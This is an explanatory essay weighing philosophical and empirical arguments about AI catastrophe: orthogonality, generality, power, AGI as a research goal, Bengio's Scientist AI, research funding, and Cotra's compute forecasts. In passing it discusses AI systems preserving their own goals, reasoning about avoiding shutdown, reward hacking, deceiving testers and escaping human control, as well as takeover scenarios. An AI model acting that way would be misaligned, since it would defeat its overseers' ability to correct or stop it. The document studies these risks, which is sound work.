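Mueller and Adams think that people who fear catastrophe expect too much of machines. The philosophers Vincent Müller (not Milton Mueller) and Michael Cannon made a narrower objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They accept both premises of the usual argument for an AI catastrophe but think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

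### Two meanings in one argument

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

They call premise 1 the singularity claim. Premise 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent's level of intelligence doesn't determine its goals. A superintelligence could, for example, want only to make paperclips. Without this premise, someone could reply that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be kinder.

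The meaning shifts between the premises. When Bostrom discusses the arrival of superintelligence, he means an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, which is general intelligence like ours but more of it. When he defends the orthogonality thesis, he means "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", the ability to find effective means to whatever end one has. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway proves nothing. (Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but there are dark feathers.)

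Müller and Cannon then try each meaning in both premises. If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, they doubt the orthogonality thesis. People can think about their goals and change them, including on ethical grounds. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. A mind that surpassed people at everything should therefore be able to rethink its goals too.

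If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon doubt the singularity claim. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, plays chess and Go far better than any person and threatens nobody, because its reasoning is limited to the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can step that far outside the game would stop there. They imagine an improved Go program, AlphaGo+++. People who accept the argument expect it to think that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first thought but not the second.

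They accept that a very capable instrumental system could still do enormous, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Häggström's reply

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because all intelligence serves some goal. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, but denies that it would usually change that goal.

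An AI whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips could consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only criterion of "better" is its present goal. It would therefore judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, and would nearly always keep the one it has. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first AI then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

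His answer about AlphaGo+++ depends on two senses of "accessible". A superintelligence can consider any thought that a person can, but it won't necessarily accept the thought, since greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose the thought is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer victories at Go, the thought is false. If it means a violation of the Ten Commandments, AlphaGo+++ can agree that the thought is true and carry on, because it doesn't care about them.

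This reply defeats the charge that the argument must change its meaning halfway. Müller and Cannon fail to separate how much of the world a system takes into account from whether it can question its final goals. A system can take a great deal into account and still never question its final goal. It also isn't arbitrary that AlphaGo+++ would think about its off switch but not about the importance of other things, because only the off switch affects how many games it wins. In one of Müller and Cannon's own examples, a general abandons a battle to win the war. She reconsiders what the problem is, but she does so for the sake of a goal she keeps.

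AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need more computing power than any machine could have, is another example. It gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. AIXI considers every computable environment but cannot revise its reward. Müller and Cannon could say that it therefore lacks general intelligence, but that would not make such an agent less dangerous.

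Häggström acknowledges a gap in his case. Objective moral truths may exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent may be able to discover them, and knowing them may compel the agent to act on them. If all three claims are true, a superintelligence would give up a goal such as making paperclips. Häggström is sceptical, but he admits that his argument is slightly circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He recommends treating the question as uncertain. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that all three claims are true, and that their truth would remove the danger completely, should reduce an estimated risk of 20% to 14%. That reduction may be too large, because the true morality might not favour people. If only pleasure counts, a superintelligence might have a duty to turn human bodies into something that feels more of it.

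The reply also assumes that the AI has a single goal by which it judges everything. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that no physical system can fully behave this way, because working out the best action in every situation is intractable. A real system may push towards an outcome in familiar circumstances without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Häggström's mechanism for protecting the goal would be weaker in such a system, and the goal might drift.

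But a goal that drifts doesn't necessarily become ethical. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion where Müller and Cannon answered critics, one reader observed that humans are generally intelligent and have devoted themselves to genocide, Fermat's last theorem and reaching nirvana. The argument for catastrophe therefore survives even if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, as long as reflection doesn't lead every mind to the same goals.

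However, the argument shows at most that catastrophe is possible. In the same discussion, Müller agreed that premise 1 may claim too much by saying that a superintelligence *would* be out of control, when most people who worry about it say only that it *could* be. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a similar point about premise 2, which establishes that a hostile superintelligence is possible but is easy to mistake for evidence that one is likely. Showing that catastrophe is probable would require evidence about which goals AI models acquire in training, which a definition of intelligence can't provide.

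### Capabilities instead of intelligence

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, proposed in 2023 that people discussing catastrophic risk should avoid the word "intelligence" and speak of capabilities. "Superintelligence" would become "superhuman capabilities". She thinks the word makes people argue about consciousness or "real understanding", neither of which a system needs to be dangerous. She also thinks it makes them think of mathematics more than politics, although skill at manipulating people may matter more to an AI trying to overpower them.

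She restates the argument for catastrophic risk in two parts:

1. The world is on track to develop generally capable AI systems within a few decades.
2. Generally capable AI systems are likely to outcompete or overpower people.

For the first part, she cites the broadening abilities of language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and scaling laws that suggest the trend will continue. For the second, she cites human domination of other species, which she attributes to general capabilities such as language and technology.

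This avoids Müller and Cannon's objection, because both parts are about what a system can do. It also makes the claims easier to test, since researchers can measure whether a model finds flaws in software without settling whether it understands them. It also connects the two framings, because people who focus on compute already use capability as the link between compute and risk.

A reader of the proposal asked Krakovna why anyone would build an AI that is highly capable of deception. A list of capabilities makes them look separate, as if developers could leave out the dangerous ones. The word "intelligence" suggests that they can't, because many abilities come from the same underlying skill. A model that negotiates well has to work out what the other side believes, which also helps it mislead them. Krakovna does expect planning, deception and scientific ability to improve together as models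 grow, but the word "capabilities" doesn't explain why. The evidence that abilities are linked in this way is mixed, since the single factor in Krakauer's data was weaker among the newest models.

Krakovna's restatement also keeps the word "generally", so it removes intelligence from the argument but not generality. Some dangers don't require generality either. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* separates loss of control, which it says depends on AGI, from threats such as biological weapons, where a system with narrow abilities could help a malicious expert. It adds that tying all catastrophic risk to AGI lets people dismiss the whole subject as distant. Someone can accept everything Müller and Cannon say and still worry about biological weapons.

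### Generality as a threshold

Some of the most pessimistic safety researchers want to keep general intelligence in the argument because they think a system either has it or lacks it. They compare it to Turing completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, while a system that falls just short can't. There is no higher level to reach, because every Turing-complete system can imitate every other.

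General intelligence, in this view, is the ability to build a mental model of anything, including things unlike any met before, and to plan with that model straight away. A person who hears the rules of an unfamiliar game can work out a strategy before playing, whereas an animal learns that a fruit is good by eating it.

If there is such a threshold, safety methods that worked on every earlier model could fail on the first one to cross it, because that model would think differently and could devise strategies no earlier model had considered. Developers might not notice that a model had crossed it, since a weak general intelligence could behave much like a very good system of the old kind. They also couldn't get the benefits while staying safely below the threshold, because a system below it would be no use for original science.

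Critics answer that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Turing completeness is very easy to achieve, and ordinary computers have had it for decades. Programmers have since combined such computers with planning methods in many ways, without general intelligence suddenly appearing. People also vary widely in their ability to understand new things and need years of education to become physicists, which is hard to explain if they all have the same all-or-nothing property.

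A compromise is that a gradual improvement can have sudden effects. Suppose that each problem a system solves allows it to solve r further problems on average. Starting from one problem, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 2.5 when r is 0.6, 5 at 0.8, 10 at 0.9, and 100 at 0.99. Once r reaches 1, the total has no limit. Steady progress in r would therefore produce almost no visible change in what the system achieved, and then a sudden, very large increase. On this account the system's way of thinking doesn't change at the threshold, so safety methods would be more likely to keep working.

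Progress so far looks gradual. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which would be strange if both had simply lacked general intelligence. Someone who believes in a threshold can reply that neither model had crossed it. But if we can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it has crossed the threshold, no test of behaviour can refute this view. The view is a reason for caution with each new model, but a poor basis for a law or a forecast.

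### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent people in AI disagreed publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, dismissed the concept on a podcast, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly compared with machines because they can't remember enough possible continuations.

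Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he said brains and AI foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) are approximate Turing machines, able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thought it more remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

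Hassabis was using the theory of computation to defend the idea of general intelligence, while Adams uses it to attack the idea. Hassabis relies on Turing's results, which ignore how long a computation takes, and Adams relies on hardness, which is a measure of that time. In Turing's sense, any ordinary computer can find the shortest tour of sixty cities, even if it needs many thousands of years. Hassabis's argument therefore depends mostly on the phrase "given enough time and memory". It shows that no subject is in principle beyond such a system, but it is little help in judging how dangerous a particular model will be next year.

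LeCun's position is no more informative about danger. If humans are specialists, then a specialised species came to dominate the planet, and a specialised machine could also be dangerous. His reassurance comes from a separate claim, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence doesn't bring any particular goal. People who fear catastrophe agree with him on this, but they expect an AI to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. LeCun's claim doesn't address that argument.

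Hassabis and LeCun disagreed less about the models of the time. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Hassabis said that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun said that large language models would not lead to it. Their views moved further apart later in the year. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* also reported LeCun's suggestion that current language models aren't intelligent, because real intelligence appears when one solves new problems without prior training. The AI proofs of autumn 2026 make this view harder to defend, because the models had been trained on a great deal of mathematics but nobody could have taught them the answers.

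### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, would frame the risk in terms of power instead of intelligence. In their central passage, quoted in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, they say that intelligence is poorly defined, especially for comparisons between species, and that "what is at stake is power—the ability to modify one's environment." They also distinguish power from capability, and conclude that this distinction rebuts the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep control, and exercising that control to become a growing share of human work.

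The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concludes that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire.

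Grace makes the same point by imagining a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from knowledge and cooperation that earlier generations built up. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant mathematicians. An AI somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann would probably not outdo a whole society by itself.

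This is a good objection to stories in which one brilliant machine takes over the world alone, but it is weaker against large numbers of machines. An AI model can read most of what people have written, and its owner can run thousands of copies that share what they learn. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at using accumulated knowledge and at coordinating. If human power comes from cooperation, machines that cooperate better than people are a reason for concern.

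The AI Futures Project mocks the complaint that intelligence is poorly defined by citing a partly humorous 2017 paper, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single measure either. A long, thin snake is bigger than a person in one way and smaller in another, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than both. Similarly, people can argue about whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but not about whether he was more intelligent than a tree shrew. A vague concept can therefore still be useful for extreme cases. But this doesn't address the main claim, that even an enormous advantage in intelligence matters only once it turns into power.

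The AI Futures Project answers that people will hand over the power themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hospitals and courts adopt complicated prediction software very slowly, because mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that individuals don't wait for their institutions, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It expects the least cautious users to set the pace, above all the AI companies, governments and armed forces. It thinks AI is spreading rapidly because it is general: a model that can do a bit of everything fits into almost any job without the years of preparation that a specialised hospital system needs. If so, generality still matters to someone who cares only about power, because it is one of the main reasons people give AI systems access to so much.

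Both camps accept that the step from intelligence to power is uncertain. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that gains in intelligence may not always bring equal gains in power. But it denies that the obstacles will happen to stop AI near the human level. In a later guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that many causal steps lie between a new capability and its effects on society, which leaves many places to intervene.

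In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales observes that most discussion of an AI takeover tries to show that AI systems might gain vast power. The argument must also show that people would lose theirs, since the first can happen without the second. A company that lets an AI manage its purchasing gives the AI power but keeps its own as long as it can take the job back. A government that could no longer function without its AI systems would have lost that option, even if none of those systems had tried to seize power.

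## What AI research should aim at: the 2025 paper against AGI as a goal

Many AI researchers and companies say they are working towards AGI, even though they disagree about what it is. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), sixteen researchers from universities, companies and non-profit groups argue that the field should pursue many specific goals instead. Their main concerns are good science and social benefit, not catastrophe. But a field's goals affect which systems people build, and therefore which dangers safety researchers have to study.

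### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. The traps are older than the current enthusiasm for AGI, but the authors think this enthusiasm makes each one worse.

The paper calls the first the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing. Salvaggio (2025), one of the paper's authors, gives an example in a separate article, *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. It follows a conversation between the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House. They began by defining AGI as a system that does anything a person can do at a computer, only better, and ended by defining it as systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that calculators and automatic telephone switchboards would meet the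 final definition.

A vague goal also leads to bad science, because almost any result can count as progress towards it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite researchers who found that a model could connect specific objects with their wider visual context and called this evidence of "imagination" without showing that it resembled human imagination. They also think researchers confuse engineering with science. Salvaggio illustrates the difference with a bridge. If it bears the weight, the engineers have succeeded, but they haven't confirmed a hypothesis that bridges understand gravity.

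Another trap is to present a choice of values as a purely technical matter. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, whose weights look neutral but reflect a choice. A person worried about catastrophe might give most weight to hacking and persuasion, while a hospital would give most weight to other abilities.

The paper uses the term "goal lottery" for cases where luck or incentives determine which goals people adopt. For example, deep learning, the method behind today's models, revived in the 2010s partly because suitable chips were already available. Incentives explain why researchers compete for the top score on popular benchmarks, even when the score is a poor guide to how a model will perform in use. The paper raises concerns even about ARC, a benchmark meant to encourage a wider range of research, because media attention has led researchers to compete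 for high scores on it too.

"Generality debt" is modelled on technical debt, the programmer's term for shortcuts that create more work later. Researchers incur it when they postpone a difficult decision in the hope that a general system will resolve it. Salvaggio gives the example of experts who accept AI's growing use of energy because they hope AGI will solve the climate crisis. Generality also makes testing harder. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but a system meant to do anything, anywhere, has no normal conditions to test it under.

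The last trap, normalized exclusion, is leaving out experts from other fields and people the technology affects. Image-recognition software mistook Black people for gorillas in 2015, and according to the 2025 paper, the problem persisted more than eight years later. Safety research may have a similar gap. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers from ten conferences and found that only 8 mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. This is partly because the study classified most research on social bias as "ethics". But it also found that, of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in terms of safety, and that count doesn't depend on how the papers were classified.

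### Many goals instead of one

The paper recommends that researchers state their goals specifically, that the field support many goals and methods, and that more communities and disciplines help choose them. A specific goal might be to detect a certain cancer in scans from hospitals whose data the model has never seen. A team can clearly fail to reach that goal, unlike the goal of "progress towards AGI". To support more goals and methods, the paper suggests dividing computing power more evenly among approaches instead of using most of it for AGI.

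The authors consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. They accept that Google DeepMind's levels of general intelligence avoid some of the traps, and they can't rule out that someone will do better. But they think that people value AGI as a goal because it gives the whole field a single vision, and that a single vision is incompatible with having many goals. They also doubt that a careful definition can remove the hopes and fears the public attaches to the word. If the field needs a common goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings.

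That goal is at least as vague as AGI. OpenAI and its fiercest critics could all endorse it, so it creates the same illusion of consensus. The paper proposes that people decide what counts as a benefit through democratic deliberation, but this only describes how they might reach an agreement.

They also concede that a strong consensus may be crucial when people have to act together, as with climate change. People who fear an AI catastrophe think AI is such a case. Settling that disagreement would require an estimate of the danger, which the paper doesn't give.

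### What the AAAI survey asked

Salvaggio links the paper to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people while a panel of 24 researchers was preparing a report on the future of the field. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Around a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

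Of the survey respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked about priorities, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly.

The 77% figure is weaker support for abandoning AGI than it seems. Someone who wants to build AGI safely could have chosen the first option. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, most respondents either opposed a halt to the research lasting until researchers know how to control such systems fully, or thought nobody could enforce one. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body, so the AGI figures may describe only part of the 475.

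The 76% figure is a forecast made before the advances of 2026. Those advances make it look less secure but don't refute it, because people still dispute whether any system is AGI, and developers have changed their methods as well as the scale of their systems. Also, most respondents were academics, while companies decide what the largest training runs are for.

### Why companies build general systems

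A company could reply to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that it pursues generality because generality has worked. A single large language model can now translate, summarise and write code, which once required separate programs, and improvements to it often help with many tasks at once. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) strongly criticise the companies' direction, but they agree that larger models, more data and more computation have brought consistent gains for a decade. They also cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, which helps explain why companies keep trying to build it.

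This success doesn't show that generality was the best goal. Companies spent most of their computing power on general models, so nobody knows what the same resources would have achieved elsewhere. Sutton's "bitter lesson" doesn't settle the question either, because he recommended general methods, and a general method can produce a specialised system. DeepMind used one method to train AlphaZero for chess and Go, but trained a separate network for each game.

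The reply is more convincing about safety. If companies are building general agents, researchers have to study general agents to understand their risks. Testing a model that only reads medical scans can't show how a system with access to email, code and money behaves when someone tries to shut it down. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could accept this and still reject AGI as a goal, since researchers can study something dangerous without wanting more of it.

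### Scientist AI

Safety researchers who start from intelligence ask what a very capable agent would try to do, and how people could change that. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller trace this approach to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They describe how a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the philosophical worry about such agents into five technical problems. One is reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing its job. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points whenever it sees a mess might cover its camera.

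Most of this research tries to give agents better goals. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, would prefer not to build powerful agents until people know how to control them. He and his colleagues argue that intelligence can be separated from agency. They say agency depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals, and what actions are open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be very intelligent but unable to act. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be very intelligent but would explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it.

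The system would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions such as how likely an action is to cause harm. The inference machine would weight several theories by their probability instead of relying only on the best one.

Suppose an AI agent that manages a power grid wants to install a software update. One theory of how the grid works has a 90% probability and implies a 0.1% chance of a blackout. A rival theory has a 10% probability and implies a 20% chance. The overall risk is

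0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

A system that used only the more probable theory would report a risk of 0.1%. If the operators accept a risk of up to 1%, the Scientist AI would block the update. Bengio and colleagues call this use a guardrail. They also want the Scientist AI to help human scientists, and to help researchers build more intelligent AI without relying on agents.

Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. A forecast that a candidate will win an election, for example, may affect the vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. They would also train it in a way that doesn't depend on its effects in the real world, so it can't learn to make its predictions come true.

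They also expect the risk of catastrophe to rise with the computing power that developers give to agents, because more dangerous plans take more computing power to work out. A more capable agent is more likely to escape human control, for example by hacking or deception, and could do more damage afterwards, for example by designing a biological weapon. They cite experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception when trained with more computing power.

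Scientist AI is supposed to become safer with more compute, rather than more dangerous. The correct probabilities are the single best solution to its training objective, and more compute should bring it closer to them. If this is right, the same 10^26 FLOP could make one system more dangerous and another safer, and a regulator who counted only operations couldn't tell the two apart.

However, the guarantee is only asymptotic, holding as compute grows without limit. A real system would have to approximate the right answer, and the approximation could be worst in unfamiliar situations, where people most need a warning. Adams's point about hardness applies here, since perfect reasoning about every possible theory is far beyond any computer.

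Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action best serves some goal, carrying it out and reporting the result. They would rely on security measures and laws to prevent this. Commercial pressure is another obstacle, because a company that sells only careful predictions would compete with companies whose agents do the work.

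### Research on compute and on particular abilities

People who think of the danger in terms of compute want different research, on how to measure training runs, keep track of chips and let governments verify an agreement. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that safety research also needs compute and competes for it with capability research and services to customers. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence over four years. Bengio and others proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

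Inspectors would find it hard to enforce such a share. They can monitor how many chips a project uses, and a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but neither can easily tell safety research from capability research. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

A third agenda is to test for specific dangerous abilities, which fits Krakovna's proposal to speak of capabilities. Researchers check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, break into a network or deceive its testers. Of the three agendas, this is the closest to the specific goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want, and companies have already adopted it in their safety policies. According to Silva and Oduro, these policies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set capability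 levels at which a company must act.

Such tests can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for. Researchers can use theory to decide what to look for and compute to decide which training runs to watch, so the three agendas depend on one another more than their supporters sometimes admit.

### Where researchers and money have gone

The evidence about how much effort each agenda receives is thin. Silva and Oduro provide some of the best of it, although they set out to study the neglect of racism. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Selected topics from the six years together were:

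| Main topic of the paper | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find failures) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't fully check) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and goals) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Technical governance and policy | 28 | 1.3% |
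| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |

Most of these papers are about understanding, attacking or adjusting existing kinds of model, which people can do whichever framing they prefer. Very few are about the theory of goals, which is central to the older argument about superintelligence. Even fewer are about governance, which would include research on tracking compute.

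The low figures for governance and dangerous-capability tests are probably misleading. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, and companies and government institutes often publish such work in their own reports. Their data also end in 2025. The exact counts are uncertain because a second language model disagreed with the first on 15% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was important enough in a paper for the paper to be included.

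Rough counts suggest that the number of people working full-time on AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, about 600 of whom did technical research. These numbers are tiny compared with the AI industry's workforce, and they don't show how many people follow each agenda.

Funding figures are even harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists new funding for resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience, but we can't tell from the total how much will go to that work. Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact, and Britain's AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project involves pledges of $500 billion over four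 years.

None of these figures separates work on agents' goals from work on compute or dangerous abilities. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) adds that foundations, governments and companies all pay for alignment research without a common way to check how much it also advances capabilities. Some money counted as safety spending may therefore help build the systems its funders worry about.

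### Whether talk of AGI serves business

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that AGI is useful to companies even if they never build it. The promise that it will arrive soon attracts investors. AI Now cites reporting on Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that investors valued at $30 billion less than a year after its founder, Ilya Sutskever, left OpenAI. The promise also makes progress look inevitable, which gives governments an excuse not to regulate the AI that people already use. And people can use it to justify almost any harm. AI Now gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concerns about the energy use of data centres because he thought people would fail to solve climate change by themselves.

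*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains why such promises can last so long. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but AGI has no agreed definition or arrival date, so a disappointing model doesn't discredit the promise, and investors can keep hoping for the next one.

AI Now also criticizes warnings about AI. It argues that people who call AI an existential threat make the technology look all-powerful, which encourages investment and an arms race with China. In its chapter on ethics and safety, the AAAI panel questions whether companies benefit from a story in which their technology ends humanity. Such a warning can attract investors who want to own something powerful, but it can also bring stricter laws, as the companies must know. Bengio's warnings are especially hard to explain as a sales pitch, because he opposes the agents that the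 leading companies want to sell.

A company's motive for making a claim doesn't determine whether the claim is true. Oil companies profit from saying that the world needs energy, but the claim is still true. AI Now's argument is a good reason to demand evidence from anyone raising money, and to regulate present harms without waiting for AGI, but it isn't evidence that powerful AI would be safe.

Talking about compute instead of intelligence wouldn't remove the commercial interest either. AI Now itself observes that the belief in scaling strengthened the few companies that already controlled the data and computing power. A company that wants $500 billion for data centres can justify it with a scaling law as easily as with the promise of AGI.

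## Predicting the date of powerful AI from computing power: the biological anchors report

Like investors, forecasters extrapolate trends in computing power, but they do so to estimate when AI will become powerful enough to change the world. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do roughly what a human brain does, and in what year somebody could afford it. She released the report in September 2020 with a post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, in which she asked readers not to share the report's charts widely because its conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's view and it might contain errors.

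Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked Cotra which decisions depended on when powerful AI would arrive. She said that if it could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years, Open Philanthropy would spend more on AI risk and could direct its grants at the institutions and methods likely to produce it. If it could not plausibly arrive within 30 years, working with high-school students and supporting broad education would make more sense, because the people who would build the technology had not yet entered the field.

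### From a brain to a year

Cotra forecast "transformative AI" instead of AGI, meaning software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made this more exact by requiring economic growth to become ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Because this definition is based on an effect, it avoids arguments about whether a machine understands anything, but it leaves open what kind of system would cause that effect. To have something she could calculate, she asked when somebody could afford to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies of it were at work.

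The calculation starts with an estimate by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith of how fast a computer must be to match the brain. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal about once a second. If each signal takes about one FLOP, the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Carlsmith's range as 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Critics often object that such an impressive organ must do much more calculation, perhaps inside the nerve cells. But there are about a thousand synapses for every nerve cell, so the activity inside a cell would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as a synaptic signal before it dominated the total.

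Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's speed, or 10^16 FLOP/s. Engineers' designs are often worse than natural ones. Eyes, for example, capture more detail than cameras, are smaller, and take fewer resources to make. She thought AI designs might be about a hundred times less efficient than the brain, but she lowered the multiplier to ten because the model would not have to do everything a brain can do.

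The hardest step is to get from the size of the model to the compute needed to train it. Cotra used six "biological anchors", which are different guesses about what the training would resemble. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives these medians, which include her adjustments:

| Anchor | What training would resemble | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain developing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
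| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 65% for all three neural-network anchors |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
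| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were far too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP, which is 10^15 FLOP/s multiplied by the 10^9 seconds it takes to grow up. Cotra raised this to 10^28, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and partly because somebody would probably have built such a model already if 10^24 were enough. For the evolution anchor, she treated natural selection as a search for a brain that can learn as a child does. About 10^16 seconds have passed since the first neurons, with roughly 10^20 animals alive at any time, each performing about 10^5 FLOP/s. She used the speed of a tiny worm because such worms are so numerous that larger animals hardly affect the total.

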